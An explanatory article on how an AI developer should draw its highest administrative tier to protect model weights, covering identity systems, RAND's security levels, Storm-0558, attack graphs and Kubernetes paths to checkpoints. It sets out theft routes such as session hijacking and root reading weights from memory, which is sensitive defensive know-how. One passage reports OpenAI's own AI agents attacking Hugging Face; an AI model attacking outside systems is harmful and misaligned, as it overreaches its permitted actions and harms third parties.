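# Which systems and staff at an AI developer belong in the highest administrative tier

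## Administrative tiers and the systems that hold model weights

An administrative tier is a class of computer systems and accounts that have about the same amount of control over an organization's other systems. Organizations sort their systems into tiers so that a break-in at an ordinary machine, which most of them expect eventually, does not spread to the rest. Tier zero is the highest class, and an intruder who controls a tier-zero system controls everything below it. Corporate IT departments developed the scheme for the directories that hold employees' accounts and passwords. Companies that build large AI models have to adapt it to different systems, because thieves most want their model weights. These are files of learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

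Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To use the weights, the thief needs enough computing power to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights.

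### Why organizations tier administrative power

When an administrator who can reset any password in the company signs in to a salesman's laptop to fix a printer, the laptop keeps proof of her identity in memory, such as a session token, so that she need not type her password at every step. An intruder who already controls the laptop can copy that proof and use it to access other systems as her. He can therefore wait on a poorly protected machine until a powerful administrator signs in, instead of attacking the company's directory.

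Nothing in a lower tier may control anything in a higher one, and nobody may use a high-tier credential on a low-tier machine. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* describes the aim as stopping lower layers from controlling higher ones "via attacks or abuse of legitimate processes". Abuse of legitimate processes matters as much as attacks, because an intruder doesn't need to steal an administrator's password if the help desk can reset it, or if the software that updates her workstation runs on a poorly guarded server. Security engineers call such a route a control path, meaning a chain of permissions through which a person or system can gain control of a given asset or read it. Tiering largely consists of finding and removing control paths from lower tiers to higher ones.

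The machine an administrator works from therefore has to be as safe as the account she uses on it. Microsoft has administrators reach the top layer only from a privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer reserved for this work. In *Phase 1* of its guidance on privileged access, Microsoft warns that a new administrative account is exposed to whatever workstation someone uses to create it, so the first setup should happen on a device known to be safe. According to RAND, the attackers who breached LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, got in through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw for which a fix had existed for more than two years.

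Microsoft's current version of the scheme replaces numbered tiers with named layers. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* puts the access control plane at the top. This layer succeeds tier 0 and includes identity systems, central access enforcement and network controls. (Microsoft's own pages omit the word "access", which makes the layer easy to confuse with a similarly named part of a computing cluster.) An account at this level can change identities and security settings and, Microsoft notes, disable the detection that might have caught it. Tier 1 has become two layers. The management plane covers the tools an IT department uses to deploy, configure and operate systems across the enterprise, and the data/workload plane covers the applications and data, including the administration of each one. Tier 2 has become user access, which covers the ordinary routes by which employees,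 partners and customers reach those systems, as well as the routes that programs use.

Microsoft puts "models, and intellectual property" in the data/workload plane, which it describes as holding the highest concentration of business value and as the main target of most attacks. This placement is consistent because the layers rank systems by what they control, and a file of weights controls nothing. But an AI developer that follows the layers strictly will leave its most valuable asset, the weights, outside the top tier.

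### From laptop to inference fleet

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, often with training state, that the training software writes during or after a run. A researcher uses most of the company's systems to produce one. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) provides an example, along with the company's undated job advertisements, which show which team is responsible for each system. The advertisements are decent evidence of a team's duties but weaker evidence of its permissions, since a team can run a system without every member having full rights over it.

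The work starts at a laptop, where the researcher writes code and signs in. The corporate IT department normally administers the laptop through device management software that can install programs and change settings on every laptop in the company. The laptop should hold no weights. RAND recommends keeping them on servers and off local devices even at the second lowest of its five security levels. But the laptop does hold the researcher's live session, which may be nearly as useful to an intruder as the weights.

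Staff sign in through the identity provider, the system that checks who someone is and issues the proof that other systems accept. In 2024 OpenAI used Microsoft's Entra ID for this and had built its own service, AccessManager, which sent each access request to the approvers named in a policy. For storage that contained weights, the policy required approval from more than one person (multiparty authorization), and access expired after a set period unless someone renewed it. Anyone able to rewrite the policy could remove the second approver. According to OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, the team that runs this platform is in the security department and governs access for staff, AI agents and workloads.

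The researcher's code then goes into a repository, and a build system tests it and packages it for the cluster. Build systems hold passwords and keys because they need access to other systems. For that reason, OpenAI restricted who could create or trigger its infrastructure pipelines and required more than one person to approve changes to the branch it deploys from. These pipelines also configure the clusters. OpenAI writes its infrastructure settings as code, and the build system enforces them at every change, usually several times a day, so a change that passes review takes effect on live machines. The infrastructure teams use these pipelines for their own work, while OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research Developer Productivity* describes engineers in the Fleet team maintaining the systems researchers use to develop, test and deploy.

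Next, a scheduler such as Slurm queues the job and assigns it to machines. OpenAI runs its research clusters on Kubernetes, an orchestration system. The servers that decide which programs run on which machines are its orchestration control plane. Researchers are users of the system and manage their jobs through web interfaces of the kind described in OpenAI's job posting *Full Stack Engineer, Fleet Scheduling*. Platform engineers administer it. The team in OpenAI's posting *Software Engineer, Fleet Infrastructure* builds the scheduling and quota systems and automates the setup and upgrading of the Kubernetes clusters. In 2024 OpenAI limited researchers' jobs with role-based permissions and with admission policies, which control how much privilege a job has on its machine and what it may reach over the network.

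Each machine in the cluster is a node, and root is the account with unrestricted power over a node's operating system. The node reads weights from storage and loads them onto its accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. While the weights are in use, they normally lie unencrypted in memory, where root can read them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed keeping them encrypted until they reach the GPU. This is a form of confidential computing, hardware protection meant to keep data in use unreadable to the machine's own administrators. In mid-2024, RAND considered it promising but not ready for production. Quite a few people work at this level. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*, one team builds and supports the company's largest training machines. Another is responsible for the uptime of the whole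 compute fleet. The systems described in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Fleet Management* track vendors as well as hardware, since some of the people who work on these machines are employed by other companies.

During training, the nodes write checkpoints to storage. OpenAI kept its research weights in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, behind private network links, and allowed traffic out of the research environment only to listed destinations. If the checkpoints are encrypted, their security depends heavily on the key management service, which holds the encryption keys and controls who may use them. A storage or platform team normally administers the storage, a security or cloud team administers the keys, and the cloud provider's staff run the underlying infrastructure for both. The group described in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Compute Infrastructure* covers storage, accelerators, networks, orchestration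 software and developer tools. If any one engineer's account had rights over all of these, the boundaries between them would not stop an intruder who stole that account.

Finally, the developer copies the finished model to the inference fleet, the machines that serve it to users. Inference operators deploy, maintain or debug those machines. At OpenAI, the operators for ChatGPT belong to the applied engineering side, and *Software Engineer, GPU Infrastructure* describes a team that both builds and operates the clusters. Serving a model quickly requires keeping its weights nearby, so OpenAI moves model snapshots from central storage to caches on the hardware, which increases the number of copies. RAND counts five environments in which weights need protection (training, research, internal deployment, the public programming interface, and deployment on another organization's premises), and it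 lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways around an otherwise good defense.

Parts of this layout are now out of date. OpenAI changed its research environment in August 2026, weeks after its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges (rights an account holds even when it doesn't need them) and begun to require stronger isolation for workloads that run untrusted code. OpenAI made these changes with attacks by its own models in mind, but a human intruder would have used much the same paths.

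### The attackers, and RAND's five security levels

How much separation a developer needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the class of attacker a system should be able to withstand, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions, in which the figures describe the effort behind a single operation.

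| Level | Attackers | People, time and budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have much less | Syndicates: major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders: significant access |
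| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

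SL3 covers both a criminal gang with no existing access and an employee who already has it. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part, and its SL3 benchmark combines both sets. The insider RAND has in mind might be a senior member of the research team. The grouping also makes sense because an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop appears as that employee on every system reached through it, so measures against insiders catch some of these intruders too.

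SL4 is the level that matters most for a developer worried about capable states. Its attackers include hackers, specialists in recruiting human sources and specialists in physical entry. The leading states can run more than 100 such operations a year, so the label "standard" fits. RAND claims only that an SL4 system can likely stop most of them. It also defines each class of attacker as having all the abilities of the classes below it, so a state at this level can have an insider as well. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. An insider gained in these ways has the same permissions as the disgruntled employee of SL3, but also has the support of a hundred people who can supply software flaws to exploit and sustain the operation for longer than he could alone.

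These levels rest on judgment, including interviews with 32 experts, and RAND offers them as benchmarks rather than a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. SL4 is probably more useful as a description of an attacker than as a checklist of measures that would stop one.

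Given that opponent, a developer has to decide which systems belong in the top tier and which people to treat as its administrators. Almost everyone would include the identity provider. The scheduler, the build system, root on a node and the checkpoint storage are harder to place, because any of them may offer a control path to the weights without having power over the identity provider. A researcher who loads and copies weights every day is not an administrator in the usual sense, but she may be able to steal the weights that the tiers are meant to protect.

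## The narrow view: the top tier is identity, keys and access policy

The narrow view limits tier zero to the systems that determine who may do what, plus anything that can take control of those systems. An AI developer that adopts this view puts its identity provider in the top tier and its model weights in a lower one, however valuable they are, because access to the weights gives no control over other systems.

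Most of the difficulty lies in the words "whatever can take control". Microsoft's first definition of tier zero began with "direct control" of a company's identities, then extended to "direct or indirect" control. *What is Tier Zero* (Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler, 2023), written for the security company SpecterOps, calls this wording unclear and proposes "a set of assets in control of enterprise identities and their security dependencies". A security dependency is a component that another component relies on for its own security. Under the clean source principle, every such dependency has to be as trustworthy as the thing that relies on it. For example, if the directory runs on a virtual machine, someone who controls the software hosting that machine also controls the directory. A security agent on the directory's server is also a dependency, because the analysts who operate such agents can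 usually run commands through them. A component counts even if breaking it alone would not give an attacker control, so a password still needs protection when the account also requires a hardware key.

### The members at an AI developer

The identity provider and the directory come first. The directory records accounts and group memberships, and the identity provider uses these records to sign people in. An intruder who can edit the directory can add himself to the group that may read checkpoints, and the storage system, working as designed, will let him in. An intruder who controls the identity provider can reset an employee's password and second factor and sign in as that employee.

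A certificate authority issues the digital certificates that machines and people use to prove who they are. Whoever controls it can make a certificate in the name of any server or administrator. SpecterOps counts certificate authorities among the systems that are almost always in tier zero, along with federation servers (which let one organization's sign-ins work at another), the servers that synchronize directories, and the systems that manage privileged accounts. Token-signing keys are used in a similar way to prove that login sessions are valid, and anyone who copies one can issue valid logins.

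The key management service belongs on the list because whoever controls it can grant themselves use of the keys to encrypted checkpoints and other data. SpecterOps' list does not name it, but it fits the rule. The cloud organization root also fits. It is the top level of a company's cloud account, and permissions pass down from it to every project, machine and storage area. Someone with Azure's Owner role at that level has full access to everything below it and can assign roles to others. An administrator of the identity provider may also be only one step from controlling the cloud root. Wavestone's *Enterprise Access Model (1/2)* points out that a Global Administrator in Entra can grant themselves full permissions in Azure.

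Network policy has the weakest claim to a place in the top tier. Rewriting firewall rules does not give someone a login, but it can remove a barrier that other defenses depend on. For example, anyone able to edit OpenAI's list of permitted destinations for outgoing traffic could open a route for stolen weights to leave. Microsoft treats network controls as support for identity systems "where required", chiefly in constrained or older environments. A developer that relies on such a list to stop theft has a stronger reason to include network controls in the top tier.

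### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The group's victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), for which a panel of officials and outside experts questioned Microsoft and other cloud companies.

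When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short digital statement of who she is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checked the signature but not whether the identity system had issued the token, so anyone with the key could get in as another user by forging a token. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let the group into mail accounts without passwords.

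That key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had set up a shared service that listed valid keys for both consumer and business systems, and it had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two apart, so business mail accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world, and the key could have given access to other Microsoft applications.

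Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into the identity system itself. It drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation, in which a signing system crashed and wrote the key into a diagnostic file that staff then moved to a less protected network. It later admitted that it had found no such file containing the key. Though unconfirmed, the explanation shows how a key could leak through a copy. The signing key belongs in tier zero, along with every place that might hold a copy of it, including backups and crash files, and the code that decides which signatures to accept.

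The case is good evidence of how much access one key can give, but weaker evidence that a company will protect its top tier once it has identified it. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing its consumer keys that year after a manual replacement led to a major outage. It also had no alarm to flag old keys. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written. The board recommended storing keys in isolated systems, replacing them automatically and often, limiting each key to one customer, and checking tokens against a record of those issued. The last two measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, which is probably as useful as guarding it better.

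### How published classifications draw the line

Security teams have published several lists of the accounts that belong in the top tier. Most cover Entra, which divides administrative power into built-in roles, and Azure, which has separate roles for machines, storage and networks. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark identifies two Entra roles as the most critical, Global Administrator and Privileged Role Administrator. Microsoft's other lists differ from one another. In *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID*, Owens, Rowland and colleagues (2025) counted 28 roles that Microsoft's documentation labels privileged, 16 for which its default settings require a second factor at every sign-in, and 14 that a ready-made access policy describes as highly privileged. Together the lists name 33 roles, and none is complete. Owens and colleagues, who work for the consultancy TrustedSec, put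 nine roles in their own top tier. SpecterOps starts with four of those nine.

Role names can also be misleading. In *Defending Tier 0*, Naunheim classifies an account by the actions its role permits and the scope in which it can perform them. His example is an administrator of cloud applications, who can manage the credentials that applications use to sign in. If her role covers the whole directory, she can take over an application with permission to edit every group and use it to add anyone to any group. If her role covers only one application, and that application can only read groups, Naunheim ranks her as an ordinary user.

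Wavestone, a consultancy, asks whether the loss of a system would spread across the whole company or be limited to a single project. It works through an attack that starts with a helpdesk account. Entra stops the helpdesk from resetting a Global Administrator's password, so the attacker resets an ordinary user's instead. This user owns an Azure subscription containing a vault, which holds the credentials of a service account that can run scripts on every workstation in the company. The attacker runs one on the Global Administrator's workstation, copies the login cookies from her browser and uses them to sign in as her. Anyone classifying accounts by Entra roles alone would have missed the ordinary user's account, because all its power was in Azure.

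| Classification | Test for the top tier | What goes there |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, cloud security benchmark | Can delegate administrator roles and read or change every resource | Global Administrator and Privileged Role Administrator, with the same restrictions for Azure's Owner, Contributor and User Access Administrator |
| SpecterOps | Has full control of the environment, or control over something that does | Four Entra roles and the tenant (the company's Entra directory as a whole), then certificate authorities and similar systems, then anything that can run code on these |
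| Owens and colleagues | Controls the Entra tenant, or has a built-in route to doing so | Nine Entra roles; email and device administrators stay one tier down |
| Wavestone | Its compromise would spread across the whole company | Identity systems, plus powerful accounts in build pipelines and endpoint security tools |
| Naunheim | Permitted actions and their scope | For example, the right to reset passwords across the whole directory |

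The classifications agree on Global Administrators but differ on indirect control. Owens and colleagues leave out routes that depend on a misconfiguration or some other extra step, while SpecterOps and Wavestone include any system that can run code on a top-tier machine. The difference may be small in practice. Owens and colleagues keep device-management administrators out of tier zero, for example, but advise companies not to use device management for the workstations of tier-zero staff. A company can put such a system in the top tier or remove its control over that tier. If it does neither, the system's administrators can still control top-tier machines without being counted in the tier.

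### Why keep it small

If the top tier has few accounts, someone can review everything they do. Microsoft recommends that administrators keep their most powerful roles inactive and activate them for a few hours at a time, after giving a reason and getting approval. According to Microsoft's guide to the Essential Eight, Australia's baseline of security measures, an attacker must then either wait for a real administrator to activate a role or request activation himself, which increases his chance of being caught. This works best when activations are rare, because if several hundred researchers activated tier-zero rights every morning, an intruder's request would look like all the others.

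The controls also make daily work harder. The Australian rules require administrators to use a separate account, keep most of those accounts off email and the web, and do administrative work in an operating environment used for nothing else. At the stricter levels, the company must also disable privileged access that has gone unused for 45 days. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes a privileged access workstation that allows neither general web browsing nor office software. An identity engineer can work this way for part of her week. A researcher who reads papers, installs code libraries and debugs jobs all day probably could not, and her manager would soon ask for an exception.

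Owens and colleagues expect some companies to let people in the lowest privileged tier, such as accountants who hold a billing role, use a single account for all their work. They accept this provided that sign-in remains strong and the role stays inactive until it's needed. That's reasonable for a billing role, but in tier zero the same exception would give control of the whole company to an account also used to open email attachments.

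Top tiers tend to grow unless someone removes accounts that no longer need the access. Microsoft's benchmark describes a financial firm with 47 Global Administrators, most of whose accounts had gone unused for more than six months. The firm reduced them to eight, few enough for a security team to monitor, and cut the number of owners of whole Azure subscriptions from 89 to 12. Microsoft does not name the firm, so the figures are better used as a target than as evidence.

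### Protecting the weights outside tier zero

Under Microsoft's scheme, a developer can leave its weights in the workload plane and still guard them as strictly as its identity provider. Microsoft divides a company's critical assets into privileged access and high-value assets. High-value assets are systems and data whose compromise could cause severe harm, up to insolvency, and a frontier developer's weights clearly fit. For such data Microsoft recommends encryption, tight access controls, separate network segments and monitoring for unusual access. Privileged access needs protection at least as strong as that given to high-value assets, so a developer can protect both equally.

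But a thief who wants the weights may not need to touch the identity systems. If he controls a researcher's laptop, he can use her live session, and the identity provider will register his activity as hers. Storm-0558 did something similar in 2021. Microsoft had bought a smaller company and issued credentials to one of that company's engineers, whose device Microsoft believes the group had already compromised. The group captured his login token, replayed it to sign in as him and read internal documents, all without forging anything or needing an administrator's account. An intruder with root on a node can take an even shorter route and read the weights from memory.

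Wavestone's test has a related weakness. It is based on the assumption that losing one project matters far less than losing everything, which is true for a company with hundreds of projects. But an AI developer whose value lies mostly in one model could keep control of its whole identity system and still have that model stolen.

Defenders of the narrow view can reply that a system's tier need not determine how strictly it is protected. SpecterOps' *Protect Critical Applications and Environments* notes that some important systems, such as a source code system, do not fit neatly into any tier. SpecterOps' software lets a company draw a separate protected zone around them. A developer could draw such a zone around its weight storage and require multiparty authorization, dedicated workstations and constant monitoring for anyone who enters.

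The separate zone has an advantage over a larger tier zero because the rule against lower tiers controlling higher ones does not cover control within a tier. If the storage engineers joined tier zero, a control path from their accounts to the identity provider would no longer break the rule, and a thief who stole one of those accounts might then take over the company. If the engineers have their own zone, the same path breaks the rule, and software can find and report it.

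The reply is less convincing about the burden on staff. The clean source principle also applies to the weights, so the zone must include every system their security depends on. At an AI developer, that may mean the scheduler, the build system and every node that loads the weights. Several hundred people could need access to at least one of these systems. Giving the zone a different name doesn't make strict controls any easier to work under, and if the developer relaxes them, the weights become less secure than the identity provider. Some would therefore drop the distinction and classify every system by whether it can reach the weights.

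## The wide view: the top tier is everything that can reach the weights

Under the wide view, an account belongs in the top tier if a control path leads from it to a place where the weights are readable, whatever the account holder's job title. A storage engineer who can open a checkpoint belongs there, and so does the employee who runs the software that updates her workstation, even if he has never seen a model file.

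The best argument for starting from the weights is that a developer cannot undo their theft. ANSSI's *Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0*, a manual from the French cybersecurity agency, explains how a company can take back its directory from an intruder by reinstalling the servers that host it, replacing the secrets the intruder may have copied, and removing the control paths that would let him return. A developer can do all of this after a theft of weights, but the thief will still have a working model. In *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*, a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, Loder (2017) was unsure whether a system that manages only some of a company's accounts belonged in tier zero, partly because the company would still control the directory after a break-in and could recover more easily. Judged by how easily a developer could recover, the weights belong in the top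 tier, along with everything that can reach them.

The wide view also fits how a state would choose its target. An intelligence service can approach whichever employee with access is easiest to win over. RAND points out that the recruiter can hide whom he works for and invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs, such as making the company more open. If the developer watches its inference operators less closely than its identity administrators, the recruiter will try the operators.

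### Direct or indirect control

Microsoft's older definition of tier zero, which UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* reproduces, covers anything with "direct or indirect administrative control" of the company's directory. Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler describe two kinds of indirect control. Control can pass along a chain, so that if A controls B and B controls C, A controls C. Control can also exist without anyone granting a permission, as when a laptop holds the live session of the person signed in to it.

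Applied strictly, the rule covers many systems and staff. The University of Texas at Austin puts its device-management and backup servers in tier zero alongside its directory administrators. Loder goes further, and points out three times how quickly the tier grows. He adds the people who administer the storage beneath the directory's virtual machines and the asset-management and configuration systems whose agents run on its servers.

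Microsoft no longer gives this wording as general advice. Its *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* now limits the old model to isolated directory environments and refers other companies to the enterprise access model. The wide view also extends the old rule's reasoning from protecting a directory to protecting weights.

RAND's SL2 benchmark gives some support for that change of target. It defines "sensitive interactions" as direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, and access to "any code or configuration files that affect the security of the system". The last part covers everyone who can edit an access policy, a firewall rule or a build system's settings. RAND requires these people to use a hardware security key and wants each interaction recorded in a log that nobody can edit.

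RAND doesn't treat everyone who can reach the weights as a highest-ranking administrator. At SL2, it allows the whole relevant development team access. At SL3, it sets a different limit for each kind of access: up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. RAND therefore supports counting everyone who can reach the weights, but its limits suggest several grades of access within that group.

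### Following the arrows backward

The developer can find everyone with a path to the weights by drawing a graph. Each account, group, machine and storage area is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if A can control or read B. The developer marks every point where the weights are readable, such as a checkpoint store or the memory of a compute node. It then marks every point with an arrow into a marked point, and repeats this step until there are no new points to mark. The marked accounts make up the top tier.

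Suppose an administrator of the device-management system can install programs on a cluster engineer's workstation. The workstation holds the engineer's live session, her account has root on a node, and the node has the weights in memory. The administrator's own permissions don't list access to the weights, so a reviewer who checked only the checkpoint store's access list would miss him, but one who worked backward from the node would find him in a few steps.

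Computer scientists call such a drawing an attack graph. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, used one to study what they named the identity snowball attack, in which an intruder takes over a machine, uses the accounts signed in there to take over more machines, and repeats the process. Their graph had only four kinds of arrow, for logins, group memberships, accounts' administrative rights, and groups' administrative rights. They tested it on one organization with several hundred thousand users and machines, and found that an intruder who took over almost any machine could then take over many others.

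The graph has to include more than recorded permissions. Bouillot and Gras, in *Chemins de controle Active Directory*, add other properties to their control paths, including which machines an account signs in to. BloodHound, a tool released in 2016, made such graphs widely available, and *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes analysing them as standard practice in enterprise security. Attackers use them too, according to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022).

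The tools now cover much of what an AI developer runs. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (2026) announced support for Okta (identity), GitHub (code) and Jamf (management of Apple computers), and Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) reports that SpecterOps has added Amazon's cloud. For Kubernetes, ANSSI's *Trusted Core* (2026) recommends the agency's own open-source tool, OSAKA. A developer would probably still have to draw the arrows itself for its job scheduler, checkpoint formats and node memory.

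### An invented developer with 120 people in the tier

The following company is invented. It has seven groups of staff who can reach the weights, and nobody belongs to more than one.

| Group | People | Path to readable weights | Left after three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity administrators | 4 | Can give any account access to checkpoints | 4 |
| Cluster administrators | 12 | Have root on nodes that load the weights | 12 |
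| Storage administrators | 6 | Can read checkpoints or change who may read them | 6 |
| Device-management administrators | 5 | Can run programs on other administrators' workstations | 5 |
| Pipeline administrators | 8 | Can release code that runs beside the weights | 0 |
| Researchers | 60 | Load and copy weights in their work | 0 |
| Inference operators | 25 | Have root on machines that serve the model | 0 |
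| Total | 120 | | 27 |

All 120 people qualify under the wide view. The narrow view would include the four identity administrators and probably the five device-management administrators, who can control the identity administrators' workstations.

The developer first requires a second person to approve every release, and software enforces the rule. Pipeline administrators can then no longer place code beside the weights on their own, which leaves 112 people in the tier. Large companies already work this way. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that production software has been reviewed and approved before it runs on Borg, Google's cluster management system. RAND says such a rule works only if nobody can get around it, whether by forcing a change through or by editing the files directly. The pipeline administrators therefore cannot control the check. In this company the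 cluster administrators run it, and they are already in the tier.

The developer then gives researchers constrained interfaces that let them work with the weights but not read or copy them in full. That removes 60 people from the top tier and leaves 52. Finally, it takes root access away from the inference operators, who use limited tools instead and call a cluster administrator when they need more. That removes another 25 people and leaves 27.

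In a real company the groups would overlap. An engineer who administers both pipelines and storage stays in the tier until the developer has removed both of her paths to the weights, so the developer cannot work out the tier's new size by subtracting the size of each group. The developer also has to count service accounts, which programs use to sign in. Loder notes that if such an account has tier-zero rights, everyone who administers the server where it is used also has access to those rights.

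Suppose each of these people's accounts had a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one being compromised would be about 70 percent with 120 accounts and about 24 percent with 27. The 1 percent is also invented, and a state would choose its targets rather than strike at random, so the figures illustrate only how much the size of the tier matters.

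### What the count misses

The eight pipeline administrators left the tier because they could no longer act alone, but any two could still approve a malicious release together. A state would need only one willing administrator, since it could steal another's session. At SL4, RAND guards against this with measures such as a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the wait, an intruder with several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight. Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler would still count all eight in the tier, since their definition includes dependencies that give an attacker no control on their own.

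The basic graph cannot show this because each arrow starts from a single account. The developer could add a point for every pair of people who can act together, but even eight administrators form 28 pairs. It may be simpler to require that the second approver come from another team, so that a thief has to control people or accounts in both teams.

A software flaw that nobody at the company knows about adds an arrow that is missing from the graph. ANSSI separates control paths, where one system legitimately manages another, from attack paths, where breaking into one system would probably lead to the other. It looks for attack paths in known weaknesses and poor configuration, taking into account which attackers the organization expects. This method misses flaws that even the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND tells developers at SL3 and above to assume that attackers have some of these,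 and to maintain two independent layers of defense, each strong enough to hold if everything else fails.

The example also leaves out people who can touch the machines, such as data-center technicians and guards. An attacker with physical access to a computer can freeze its memory chips with liquid nitrogen, restart it with special software and recover encryption keys. At SL4, RAND wants enough guarding that one or two people cannot reach the machines holding the weights without further approval. Suppliers create similar gaps. ANSSI warns that a company that outsources administration depends on the security of the supplier's systems.

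Some arrows also appear only occasionally. Dunagan and colleagues collected their login data over a short period, such as a week. An administrator's monthly login to a poorly protected machine could easily be missing from a graph based on that data, and one such login may be enough for an intruder willing to wait a year.

### If everyone is in the tier

Critics of the wide view can say that a top tier that includes everyone protects nothing. Loder, who favors a strict reading of indirect control, admits that a company may find that everything it runs is tier zero. The tier's controls would also fail, because a security team can review every action of four identity administrators but would struggle to do the same for 120 people, half of whom load weights as part of their normal work.

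Defenders reply that the 120 are only a starting point, because the graph that finds them also shows which connections to remove. In ANSSI's method, the company starts with the few systems on which central administration depends, then adds whatever controls them or could take them over. It then removes permissions and fixes weaknesses, and systems that no longer have a path to those first systems leave the tier. The company repeats the analysis every time the boundary moves. Loder would rather end up with five top-tier credentials than 100.

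There is evidence that removing a few arrows can make a large difference. The software built by Dunagan and colleagues looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would separate large parts of the graph. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposed change, and the software learns from the answers which changes are practical. In the organization they studied, it found changes that would leave an intruder with 96 percent fewer machines from which to start a large-scale attack. This took a few hours of the administrator's time. Later researchers improved the calculation. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) gives a way to find the best set of arrows to block in graphs with the structure typical of corporate directories.

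An AI developer is unlikely to get the same result with so little work. The 96 percent figure comes from one organization and measures how far an intrusion could spread, not whether it could reach a particular file. Many of the changes there were also easy, such as removing rights that people had kept after changing jobs or having powerful accounts sign in only from a secure machine. At the invented developer, 85 of the 93 people who leave the tier are researchers and inference operators, who use their access every day. Removing that access means building new tools for them, and they still have a path to the weights until those tools work.

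The developer could meanwhile put the strictest controls on the 27 and use hardware keys and close monitoring for the other 93, much as RAND sets different limits for different kinds of access. But it would need boundaries inside the top tier, since the basic tier rule doesn't cover control paths between members. Microsoft's old definition treats all tier-zero systems as equally sensitive because they effectively control one another. A researcher who can read the weights but cannot reset a cluster administrator's password doesn't have that kind of control.

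## Cluster schedulers, orchestration and root on a node

A cluster administrator can usually read her company's checkpoints even if her account has never had access to the checkpoint store, because she controls the machines that run the jobs allowed to open them. The twelve cluster administrators at the invented developer therefore stayed in the top tier.

When a training job starts, it receives a credential, often a service account token, which it presents to the checkpoint store to get the checkpoint file. If the developer encrypts its checkpoints, the key management service also checks the job's identity before letting it decrypt them. The job then loads the weights into its node's memory, where they have to be readable because the chips compute with the actual numbers.

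An administrator with root on that node now has two ways to take the weights. She can read the memory of any program on the machine, which leaves no trace in the store's log, or use the job's token to request the checkpoint, which looks like a routine request from the job. Reading memory may yield only part of a large model's weights, because developers spread them over many nodes. But the token may give access to the whole checkpoint unless the developer has restricted it, for example to certain files for a few hours.

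Someone who controls the orchestrator can get the same access without starting as root. They can run a program on the node with enough privilege to become root, or run their own program under the job's identity. Neither method requires permission on the checkpoint store.

### Kubernetes permissions that lead to the weights

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each a small group of containers (packaged programs) on one node. It divides a cluster into namespaces, often one per team or project. According to *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, the official Kubernetes guidance on permissions, anyone who can start a pod in a namespace can access the secrets and storage volumes there by attaching them to the pod, and can run the pod under any service account in the namespace. So if a team runs its small experiments in the same namespace as its main training run, anyone who can start an experiment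 can use the training run's access to checkpoints.

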